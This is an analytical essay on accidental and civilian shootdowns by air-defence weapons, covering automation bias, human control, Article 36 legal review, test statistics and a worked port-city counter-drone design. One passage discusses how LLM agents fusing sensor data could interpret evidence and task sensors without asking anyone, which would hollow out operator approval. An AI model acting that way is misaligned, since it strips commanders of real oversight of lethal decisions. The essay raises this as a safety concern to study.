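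An explosion in Bahrain on 9 March injured 32 civilians, and the US military said that an Iranian drone had struck a residential area. Twelve days later, Bahrain's government acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved in intercepting a drone there (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026). *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, by Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, reported no drone debris and concluded with moderate to high confidence that the interceptor came from an American-operated battery. If there was a drone, it was a lawful target, and the legal questions concern the harm the interceptor caused. Otherwise, this was a false engagement over a residential area.

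Early official accounts deserve caution. In 1988, Crowe's first public account repeated the crew's false belief that the Iranian airliner had been diving outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that investigators found it had been climbing inside the corridor.

### What the causes have in common

| Case | Who decided to fire | Time for the decision | Main causes | Safeguard most likely to have helped |
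|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | The captain | Under a minute at the end | Misidentification, false expectation | Altitude trend on the captain's display |
| Tornado | The battery crew | About a minute | Misidentification, over-trust, lost communication, transponder fault | A target profile limited to missiles Iraq had |
| F/A-18 over Iraq | Nobody, for that shot | None | Misidentification, over-trust | A hold on firing until someone confirms the mode |
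| Flight 752 | The operator | Ten seconds, by an Iranian commander's account | Misidentification, false expectation, lost communication | A closed airport, or a launcher that locks when its link fails |
| USS Gettysburg | The captain | Unclear | Misidentification, false expectation, lost communication, equipment faults | A warning that the friend-or-foe equipment had failed |
| USS Jarrett | The gun | Seconds | Misidentification | A no-fire sector around the battleship |
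| Yugiri | An officer | No deadline | Misidentification, an early order | A block on firing until the aircraft is clear |
| South African gun | Nobody | None | Mechanical fault | Solid stops on the mounting |

A person made the decision in five of the eight cases, so approval mode by itself is weak protection. Three of those five people reasonably expected an attack, which led them to read an ambiguous track as one. Operators of defensive weapons will nearly always expect an attack, because commanders have little reason to arm the weapons otherwise.

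Most of the safeguards in the last column work before the weapon fires and don't require anyone to think quickly. Two of them, the altitude display and the equipment warning, give a person better information, and the rest restrict what the weapon can do.

Designers cannot use these cases to estimate how often operators fail, because inquiries follow shootings and hardly anyone investigates an operator who looked at an airliner and correctly held fire. The crew of the Sides did that in 1988, and we know this only because the Vincennes fired. Experiments are a better guide to failure rates, although they have their own problems.

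### Experiments on trust and attention

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine fails to flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both errors with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. These students missed 41% of the events that the computer failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. They also followed the computer's wrong advice about 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed that it was wrong.

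Reliable machines can make this worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulator and manage fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. The volunteers caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it was constant. When watching the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

A separate problem is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In simulated baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. An operator in veto mode has a similar job, since the wrong engagements that need a veto should be rare. Attention also fades with time. In Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments, volunteers who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps became noticeably worse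 at spotting them within half an hour.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, is the study closest to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from either a person or an AI system, and could then change their minds. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore leave operators more prone to this bias than no course would, although the study compared different people rather than following anyone through training.

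Its participants were members of the public, who faced no danger and no deadline like the one on the Vincennes. But professionals are susceptible too. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a course on AI. Half received advice from a language model, with deliberate errors inserted in some cases. Their diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower than those of doctors who received advice without errors. The trial was small, and the doctors had far more time than a missile crew does, but it suggests that better models and some training have not eliminated the bias.

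An imperfect human check can still be useful. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target once in every hundred engagements, and its supervisor misses 30% of these mistakes, the same miss rate as the baggage screeners. The supervisor then prevents seven mistaken engagements in every thousand and lets three through. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how many real threats the supervisor also stops the weapon from engaging, which most of these experiments did not measure.

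### Whether human control has become nominal

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of automation have left operators with a small and nearly impossible job. Meaningful control requires an operator to understand how the weapon selects targets, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its choices. In their view, complex software, limited information and short deadlines undermine all three. They also worry that, because states treat air defence as unproblematic, its practices have set a low standard for what counts as human control of other weapons.

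The Tornado case fits the argument almost perfectly. The Patriot crew did not know how broad the target profile was, had little information about the surrounding airspace, and had learned to trust the system. The argument fits the Vincennes and the Gettysburg less well. Both captains had real control because they could refuse to fire, as Rogers did at first, but they made their decisions based on false information.

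Many people who worked on these systems think the problem can be fixed. The Defense Science Board wanted new software, displays and training to give Patriot crews more control. John Hawley, an army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in a 2017 essay for the think tank CNAS that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to resolve. He nevertheless puts much of the blame on training. He calls a weapon with a badly trained crew a "de facto fully automated system", which implies that a well-trained crew can keep it from being one.

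Which side is right depends largely on how much time the operator has. When an operator has a minute or more, as with the Tornado and most drones, the reply is convincing, because the missing information existed and someone could have put it on the screen. When an operator has a few seconds, Bode and Watts are right and no display will change that, so the effort should go into the limits that a commander sets beforehand.

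Newer software may move the problem to an earlier stage. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers large-language-model agents that combine data from many sensors. Such an agent might decide that two conflicting speed readings belong to the same object, choose which sensor to believe, and task another sensor without asking anyone. An operator may then approve every shot and still have no real influence, because the agent has already interpreted the evidence. Davidovic concludes that, for the foreseeable future, armed forces cannot justify using these agents for data fusion in lethal operations.

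Her argument is philosophical, and she accepts that it is unclear how far such systems have come in practice, though she cites a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that plans for agents in battle management. Hepworth and colleagues welcome a shift in the human role from control to command, but a commander also needs an accurate account of what is happening. For a defensive weapon, a sensible minimum is that the operator can always see the original sensor readings behind a fused track. That would have been enough on the Vincennes if someone had checked the readings.

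### Design measures and the evidence for them

The cases most strongly support independent confirmation. The crew of the Sides had the right answer in 1988, and the Tornado's board of inquiry thought that a fuller view of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the jet. But confirmation helps only if the second source can be right when the first is wrong. Three other sailors on the Vincennes backed up the report that the airliner was descending, possibly because they had heard it from the petty officer. A Navy officer told reporters that the Gettysburg's friend-or-foe problem existed "across the board", so a second cruiser might have made the same mistake. A confirming source should therefore use a different sensor or different software, and its operator should give an opinion before hearing anyone else's. Operators have time for this against a slow drone but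 not against a supersonic missile.

Displays should show the measurements behind a label. MIT Technology Review describes how Patriot presented its conclusions to the crew as icons, and an icon for an anti-radiation missile does not show that the same track would also fit a landing jet. After the Vincennes shooting, Crowe recommended that the main display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that it separate crucial data from the rest. The Gettysburg and Tornado cases suggest that a crew also needs to know whether an aircraft did not reply or the friend-or-foe equipment could not have received a reply. The screen could show when that equipment last received a correct reply from any friendly aircraft, and warn the crew if that was too long ago.

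Showing operators the computer's confidence can also help. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 flight instructors in a simulator, where an automated aid gave advice about ice building up on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment had fewer stalls and were more willing to reverse a wrong response. The benefit depends on the confidence figure being accurate. An overconfident classifier, like those Lehmann and colleagues tested on cloudy images, would make the display harmful. Raw measurements are safer in that respect, but they take longer to read.

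A workload cap limits how many decisions the system gives to one person. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues supports such a cap, since volunteers missed two-thirds of failures while busy, but similar volunteers with nothing else to do caught nearly all of them. Rogers had to deal with gunboats, a jammed gun and an aircraft within the same few minutes. The cap has to specify where the extra decisions go. If each decision takes 15 seconds, a console might accept four tracks a minute and pass the fifth to a second operator. Without a second operator, nobody examines the fifth track. Commanders can also rotate operators every half-hour or so, which requires only extra people, though a small crew may not have enough of them.

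Adding a second person to the same console helps much less than one would expect. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that pairs were just as likely as people working alone to follow a computer's wrong advice and to miss what the computer missed. The second person needs a different job, such as looking only for evidence that a track is civilian, using flight schedules and the altitude record, while the first assesses the threat.

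The Vincennes had lost this kind of check when Rogers moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him and left a less experienced officer in the old post, so nobody reliable was filtering the reports. Crowe wanted senior officers to confirm or reject any important report that arrived just before firing, and the captain's air defence adviser to be relieved of radio duties.

Anyone on watch should also be able to put a hold on a single track. A lawyer was one of the first people to notice the mistake on the night of the Gettysburg shooting. A mistaken hold could let a missile through, so the hold might lapse after a few seconds unless a senior officer confirms it. The designer could also prevent holds on tracks that move at missile speed.

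Drills with false alarms address operators' habit of agreeing with the machine. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Some students experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that these could happen. Those who had experienced them checked the computer's later advice significantly more thoroughly. Some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. In the study of pairs, training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but they missed just as many events that the computer failed to report.

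The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained mainly to recognise generic threats, not to identify false alarms, and the board of inquiry listed this among the causes. A useful drill would break the friend-or-foe equipment without telling the crew, send a friendly jet home late, and include a raid in which most of the tracks are real threats. Without those threats, operators would learn to hold fire in every drill and would carry that habit into combat. The drill should continue after the first mistaken shot so that someone practises ordering a cease-fire. Since the Gettysburg shooting, the Navy has started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis, according to TWZ.

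## Testing a design and reviewing its legality

Better displays and harder drills reduce mistakes, but someone other than the designer must still judge whether the weapon is fit to use. International law requires the state that builds or buys the weapon to make that judgment.

### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Because of the word "some", a reviewer can approve a gun for the open sea and forbid its automatic mode in a harbour.

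The Protocol does not specify who carries out the review. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that a standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander could do it. Buchan doubts that a commander would have the technical knowledge to review a complex AI weapon. The reviewer must understand the test results well enough to question the people who produced them, but does not have to be an engineer.

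*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), by the ICRC, recommends that states review a weapon at the design stage, again while prototypes are being developed and tested, and in any case before signing a production contract. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's or another state's. Australian Department of Defence rules require staff to involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision point and to have the weapon reviewed before it enters service. Early reviews also help preserve a weapon's defensive capability. If a lawyer notices at the design stage that a gun cannot receive civil transponder signals, engineers can add a receiver. If the problem is noticed only after delivery, the navy may have to give up the gun's automatic mode instead.

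For a networked defence, the reviewer also has to decide what counts as the weapon. Buchan would review Iron Dome as a whole, because the steps from identifying a rocket to intercepting it form an unbroken chain. By the same reasoning, the review of a counter-drone battery includes its tracking software, even if a different company supplies the software.

The ICRC guide lists the evidence a reviewer needs, including a full technical description, the intended targets, the accuracy and failure rate of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon affects, and whether its effects can be confined in time and space. The guide also says reviewers should have the power to order tests. A buyer should therefore make access to test data and raw logs a term of the contract, since a seller has little reason to hand them over after signing.

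The legal review of an autonomous weapon requires more evidence than the review of a rifle. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that a traditional reviewer presumes the human operator will comply with the law. When software selects the target, the reviewer has to examine how it does so. Buchan adds that engineers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so good test results may be "more luck than judgement". In his view, technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the weapon is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may limit the weapon to defence or to stable surroundings, require direct human control, or refuse to approve it.

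The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. In Buchan's example, an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist of conditions for commanders. Such conditions protect civilians only if the operators can comply with them under attack, so it is better to build them into the software where possible.

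### States outside the Protocol

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 that were known to review new weapons. Among states that have not joined, he knows of only two that review them, the United States and Israel. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but does not say that customary law requires them.

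The ICRC guide says the duty to review weapons arguably applies to every state, because a state that may not use unlawful weapons has to find out which ones are unlawful. Buchan derives a narrower duty from the obligation in the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for the law. It requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield but not during research, and the review has to cover only the law of armed conflict. Under this duty, a designer's first mandatory review may come late, when changes are expensive.

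States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how rigorous they are. Australia has convened meetings at which governments describe their procedures, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third, held in Geneva in March 2025. The CCW experts' draft of December 2025 also encouraged such exchanges. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a few participants objected that the text only recommended reviews, testing and training when it should require them.

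### When a change needs a new review

Buchan thinks a modified weapon counts as new only if the change is material. For example, changing defensive cyber software so that it attacks the enemy's network is material, but making a drone lighter to save fuel is not. Australia instead plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. The ICRC requires a new review whenever a change, including one produced by machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or engages targets.

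These positions lead to similar results for most changes to a defensive weapon.

| Change | Is a new review needed? |
|---|---|
| A lighter mounting with the same performance | No |
| A retrained target classifier | Yes, because retraining can alter any of its decisions |
| A lower firing threshold | Yes, unless the last review approved a range that includes it |
| A display that no longer shows altitude | Yes, because operators lose a way to verify targets |
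| The same gun, moved from the open sea to a harbour | Yes, unless the last review covered harbours |
| A new treaty that binds the state | Yes, even though the weapon is the same |

Retraining causes the most difficulty. If an enemy changes its drones every month, a defence that waits six months for each review will always have an outdated classifier. The state could agree in advance on a shorter review for updates that keep the same target classes and limits. Engineers would freeze the new version, run it on a large set of recorded tracks not used in training, and give the results to the reviewer. They would need to replace some of those tracks regularly, because a team that sees the results after every update will gradually fit its software to the test.

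A weapon that keeps learning in use has no fixed version to test. Lundgren and Wood think such weapons almost certainly cannot undergo the testing and verification that armed forces need before fielding them. Recording data during use and retraining the classifier afterwards is safer for a defensive weapon.

### How many trials a rare error requires

After 50 independent live trials without a false engagement, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the weapon's false-engagement rate is below about 6% per trial. Suppose the weapon wrongly fires at a harmless object with probability p in each trial. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate after n clean trials is about 3/n.

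Fifty trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Showing a rate under 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, a weapon with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass the 30,000-trial test one time in twenty.

One false engagement raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, and two raise it to about 63,000. Testers should set the number of trials beforehand, since a team that can extend the test whenever it fails has several chances to pass. If engineers fix the software after a false engagement, the count should restart, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

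The trials must also be independent. Flights on the same day share weather and radar settings, so 100 flights on each of 300 days are not 30,000 independent trials. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are. With m at 100 and ρ at 0.1, the 30,000 flights count as only about 2,750 independent ones, enough to show a rate below about 1 in 900.

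Even a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be far too high. If 200 airliners a day pass a battery in automatic mode, it will shoot at one every 50 days on average. No navy can run enough test flights to prove that the error rate is low enough for that traffic.

The designer can instead combine safeguards. Suppose a height filter and a transponder check each pass 9,000 trials, which shows that each fails less than once in 3,000 flights. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same flight less than once in 9 million. But if a single fault, such as a power loss, disables both once in 100,000 flights, they fail together at least that often. Testers should therefore spend much of their effort looking for faults that can disable more than one safeguard.

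The same statistics apply to missed engagements. If the battery stops all 60 test drones, testers can say that it misses fewer than about 5% of drones. A weapon that never fires will pass any test for false engagements, so reviewers need the rates of both false and missed engagements from the same version with the same settings.

### Simulation and an enemy who adapts

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for testing that includes realistic simulations of the places where armed forces will use the weapon. Engineers can run a million virtual flights in which transponders fail, storms push aircraft off course and drones arrive from every direction. They can concentrate on conditions too rare or too dangerous to stage with real aircraft, then weight the results by how often those conditions occur.

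However, the 3/n rule then describes the weapon's error rate in the simulator. Suppose one real flight in 1,000 involves a condition that the programmers left out, and the weapon fires wrongly in a tenth of those cases. The real error rate is at least 1 in 10,000, even if the weapon made no errors in a million simulated flights. Testers can look for omissions by installing the battery at its real site with the firing circuit disconnected and recording what it would have shot at. At an airport with 200 flights a day, they would record 30,000 tracks in 150 days.

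An enemy weakens both kinds of evidence, because the rule assumes future tracks will resemble the tested ones. A flight pattern that fools the weapon may occur once in a million ordinary flights, but an enemy who discovers it can use it for every drone in a raid. Buchan describes attacks in which someone alters a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military vehicle. Over a city, an enemy might fly a drone close behind an airliner, hoping the battery will either hold fire or hit the airliner.

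To assess a design's resistance to deliberate deception, a reviewer should ask for the results of attacks by a separate team that knows the design. If the team fails for 200 hours, this shows only that those people, with those tools, could not defeat the design in that time. It does not establish an error rate. The state should repeat the exercise when the enemy changes tactics.

### Testing the operator with the weapon

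Testing the weapon and the operator separately can make the pair look safer than it is. Suppose the weapon recommends a wrong target once in 1,000 decisions, and operators in a laboratory accept 10% of obviously wrong recommendations. Multiplying the figures gives one false engagement in 10,000 decisions. But the tracks that mislead the software often mislead people too. If half the wrong recommendations are convincing, and operators accept 90% of those and 10% of the rest, they accept half of all wrong recommendations, and the real rate is one in 2,000.

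Testers should use mistakes the weapon actually makes, the real console and the people who will operate it. The mistakes also have to be rare, or operators will expect them. For example, thirty operators could each complete a session of 50 decisions, with 15 seconds per decision and one wrong recommendation among the 50. If all thirty reject the wrong recommendation, operators probably accept fewer than 10% of such mistakes. If one operator accepts it, the upper limit rises to about 15%.

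| Condition | What the testers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Present tracks at the rate expected in a raid, then at twice that rate | The share of wrong recommendations that operators refuse |
| Lost link | Cut the link to a launcher during a countdown | Whether the launcher takes its default action and the operator knows what it did |
| Decoys | Mix cheap drones carrying radar reflectors with the attackers | Interceptors wasted and attackers missed |
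| Civilian traffic | Fly real aircraft near the firing boundary with the firing circuit disconnected, some with transponders off | Shots the weapon would have fired at them |

Tests should also expose crews to jamming, decoys and diverted airliners together, since a raid brings them all at once. Tests cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack, so they probably overstate how well crews will perform. A cautious reviewer would therefore require a margin, such as approving the console for three decisions a minute if operators began to fail at four.

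### Records for an investigation

The GGE on LAWS draft would have required states to have effective internal means of investigating and reporting incidents that may violate the law. An investigator needs the following records to establish why a weapon fired:

- raw data from every sensor, together with the fused track and each label that software or a person gave it
- the software version, the settings in force, and who approved each change
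- the control mode, the weapons control order and the limits on area, time and targets
- what the operator's screen showed, and every button the operator pressed
- radio and intercom recordings, including warnings from outside the crew
- the health of each link and sensor, and the launcher's measured position and heading
- each launch, abort and stop order, with the time the weapon carried it out
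- where interceptors and debris fell, and whom they harmed

All the clocks must agree, because if the console's clock is two seconds behind the launcher's, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an operator pressed the veto button before or after the launch. The system should encrypt its records in case the enemy captures the launcher, and send copies to a second site in case an attack destroys it. Raw radar data takes up a lot of storage, so the recorder might overwrite it after a day unless somebody marks an incident.

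Crews should also keep records of tracks they correctly refused. These would help show how often operators succeed and which harmless objects the software most often flags.

### A battery beside a port city

Suppose a navy wants to protect a pier and a fuel depot at the edge of a port city. The enemy sends up to forty attack drones at a time from the sea, flying at 50 m/s, and sometimes flies quadcopters from inside the city. About 200 airliners a day use the local airport. A hospital helicopter flies at short notice, often across the harbour.

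The proposed battery has a radar that detects attack drones at 10 km, cameras, a jammer and three operators. It fires interceptor drones that fly at 70 m/s and carry a small explosive charge. The designer has rejected a gun because rounds that miss could land among ships or houses. A coastal radar detects raids 60 km out, about 17 minutes before the drones come within the battery's range.

| Target class | Control mode | Default action |
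|---|---|---|
| A lone attack drone from the sea | Approval for that track | Hold fire and keep tracking |
| A formation of attack drones | One approval for a frozen list of tracks | Hold fire on any track not on the list |
| Attack drones arriving separately in a mass raid | Veto, once the commander switches on a "raid mode" | Fire only if the track passes every test, otherwise refer it to an operator |
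| A quadcopter | Approval, with jamming considered first | Hold fire |
| Anything that may carry people | No engagement by this battery | Hold fire and alert the air defence commander |

Raid mode works only over the sea, in a 90-degree sector that starts 2 km from the shore. It lasts 30 minutes and covers 20 targets, and the commander can renew it early. The software keeps the mode locked until air traffic controllers confirm that they have closed the sector and the harbour authority confirms that no vessel is underneath. A track must be low, fly at the drones' usual speed and come from the open sea, and the radar and camera must classify it the same way.

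These filters do not reliably exclude the helicopter. It can slow to a drone's speed, and when it brings a patient back from a ship, it also comes from the sea. The designer therefore has it broadcast its position on an encrypted link and surrounds it with a no-fire zone 1.5 km in radius. If the signal stops, the zone grows at 80 m/s, the helicopter's top speed. After a minute its radius is 6.3 km, and the battery can no longer fire automatically across much of the sector. Operators can still approve shots there at drones they can identify.

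If the console loses contact with a launcher, the launcher locks, and interceptors in flight break off and come down in an empty area of sea. The designer connects each launcher by both buried cable and radio to make the link harder to cut. The crew must also keep its own jammer off the frequencies that carry abort orders.

Any crew member can put a hold on a single track. An operator can stop fire in one sector, and a switch can cut power to every firing circuit. The crew can call off an interceptor for most of its 43-second flight to a drone 3 km away, which gives the operators a real veto.

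### Judging the port-city design

The design satisfies distinction best where a person approves each shot. Purpose-built attack drones are military objectives by nature, and the battery never fires automatically at quadcopters, which may be civilian. For raid mode, the commander has to list everything else that could match the filters. Suppose the commander finds that the coastguard flies a search drone over the same water at 45 m/s. On the ICRC's reading, switching on raid mode without first finding this out would be an indiscriminate attack. The coastguard would have to ground its drone during raids or fit it with the same kind of position signal as the helicopter.

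The need for raid mode depends on whether operators can verify the targets themselves. An operator has 87 seconds to decide about a drone first seen at 10 km, and needs 15 seconds for a single drone or 30 for a formation. Suppose forty drones cross the 10 km line together, twenty of them in two formations and twenty flying separately. Two operators each approve a formation and then have time for three single drones. The third operator has time for five single drones, which leaves nine for raid mode.

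Two more operators could decide about all nine. If they can sleep near the pier, 17 minutes is long enough for them to reach their consoles. A reviewer could reasonably find this feasible and refuse raid mode for raids of forty. The navy would have a better argument for using raid mode against raids of eighty, so the software should unlock it only when there are more tracks than the crew can decide about.

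The choice of means is mostly sound. Interceptor drones do less damage when they miss than missiles or a gun would, and most of the debris falls into cleared water. The reviewer should still ask whether the battery could stand on the outer breakwater, farther from homes. There it could also intercept incoming drones farther from the city, although the crew would be more exposed.

The stopping controls let the crew cancel an attack only if someone is free to use them. The ICRC does not accept technical features, such as automatic deactivation, as sufficient precautions by themselves. If all three operators are busy approving shots, nobody is supervising raid mode, and in practice the crew has only authorised its attacks in advance. The reviewer should require one more person whose only task is to watch the automatic engagements.

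The amount of testing that raid mode needs depends on closing the sector. Suppose the mode runs for 50 hours a year. At the normal rate, about 420 airliners would cross the sector in that time, and even a weapon with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would shoot at one every 24 years. If closure reduces this traffic to one stray aircraft per 100 hours, an error rate of 1 in 100 means one shooting in 200 years, and testers need only 300 clean trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 100. But a stray is likely to have a dead radio or a failed transponder, so the trials have to reproduce aircraft with those faults.

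A reviewer could refuse raid mode for several reasons even if the tests go well. The closure depends on civilian controllers, who may not be able to divert every airliner in 17 minutes. The separate team may find a way to make a harmless aircraft match the filters. The ICRC also wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present, and a harbour beside a city is unlikely to meet that condition. The navy could answer that the cleared sector meets the condition even though the city does not, and that no binding rule yet imposes it.

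The approval modes could pass review once the joint tests are complete. The reviewer should not approve raid mode before seeing evidence from several months of testing at the site with the firing circuit disconnected. If that evidence is good, the reviewer could approve it for one year, for the closed sea sector only, with five operators and a separate supervisor. The approval should lapse if engineers retrain the classifier without a further review, or if the logs show that the weapon came close to firing at an aircraft with people on board.
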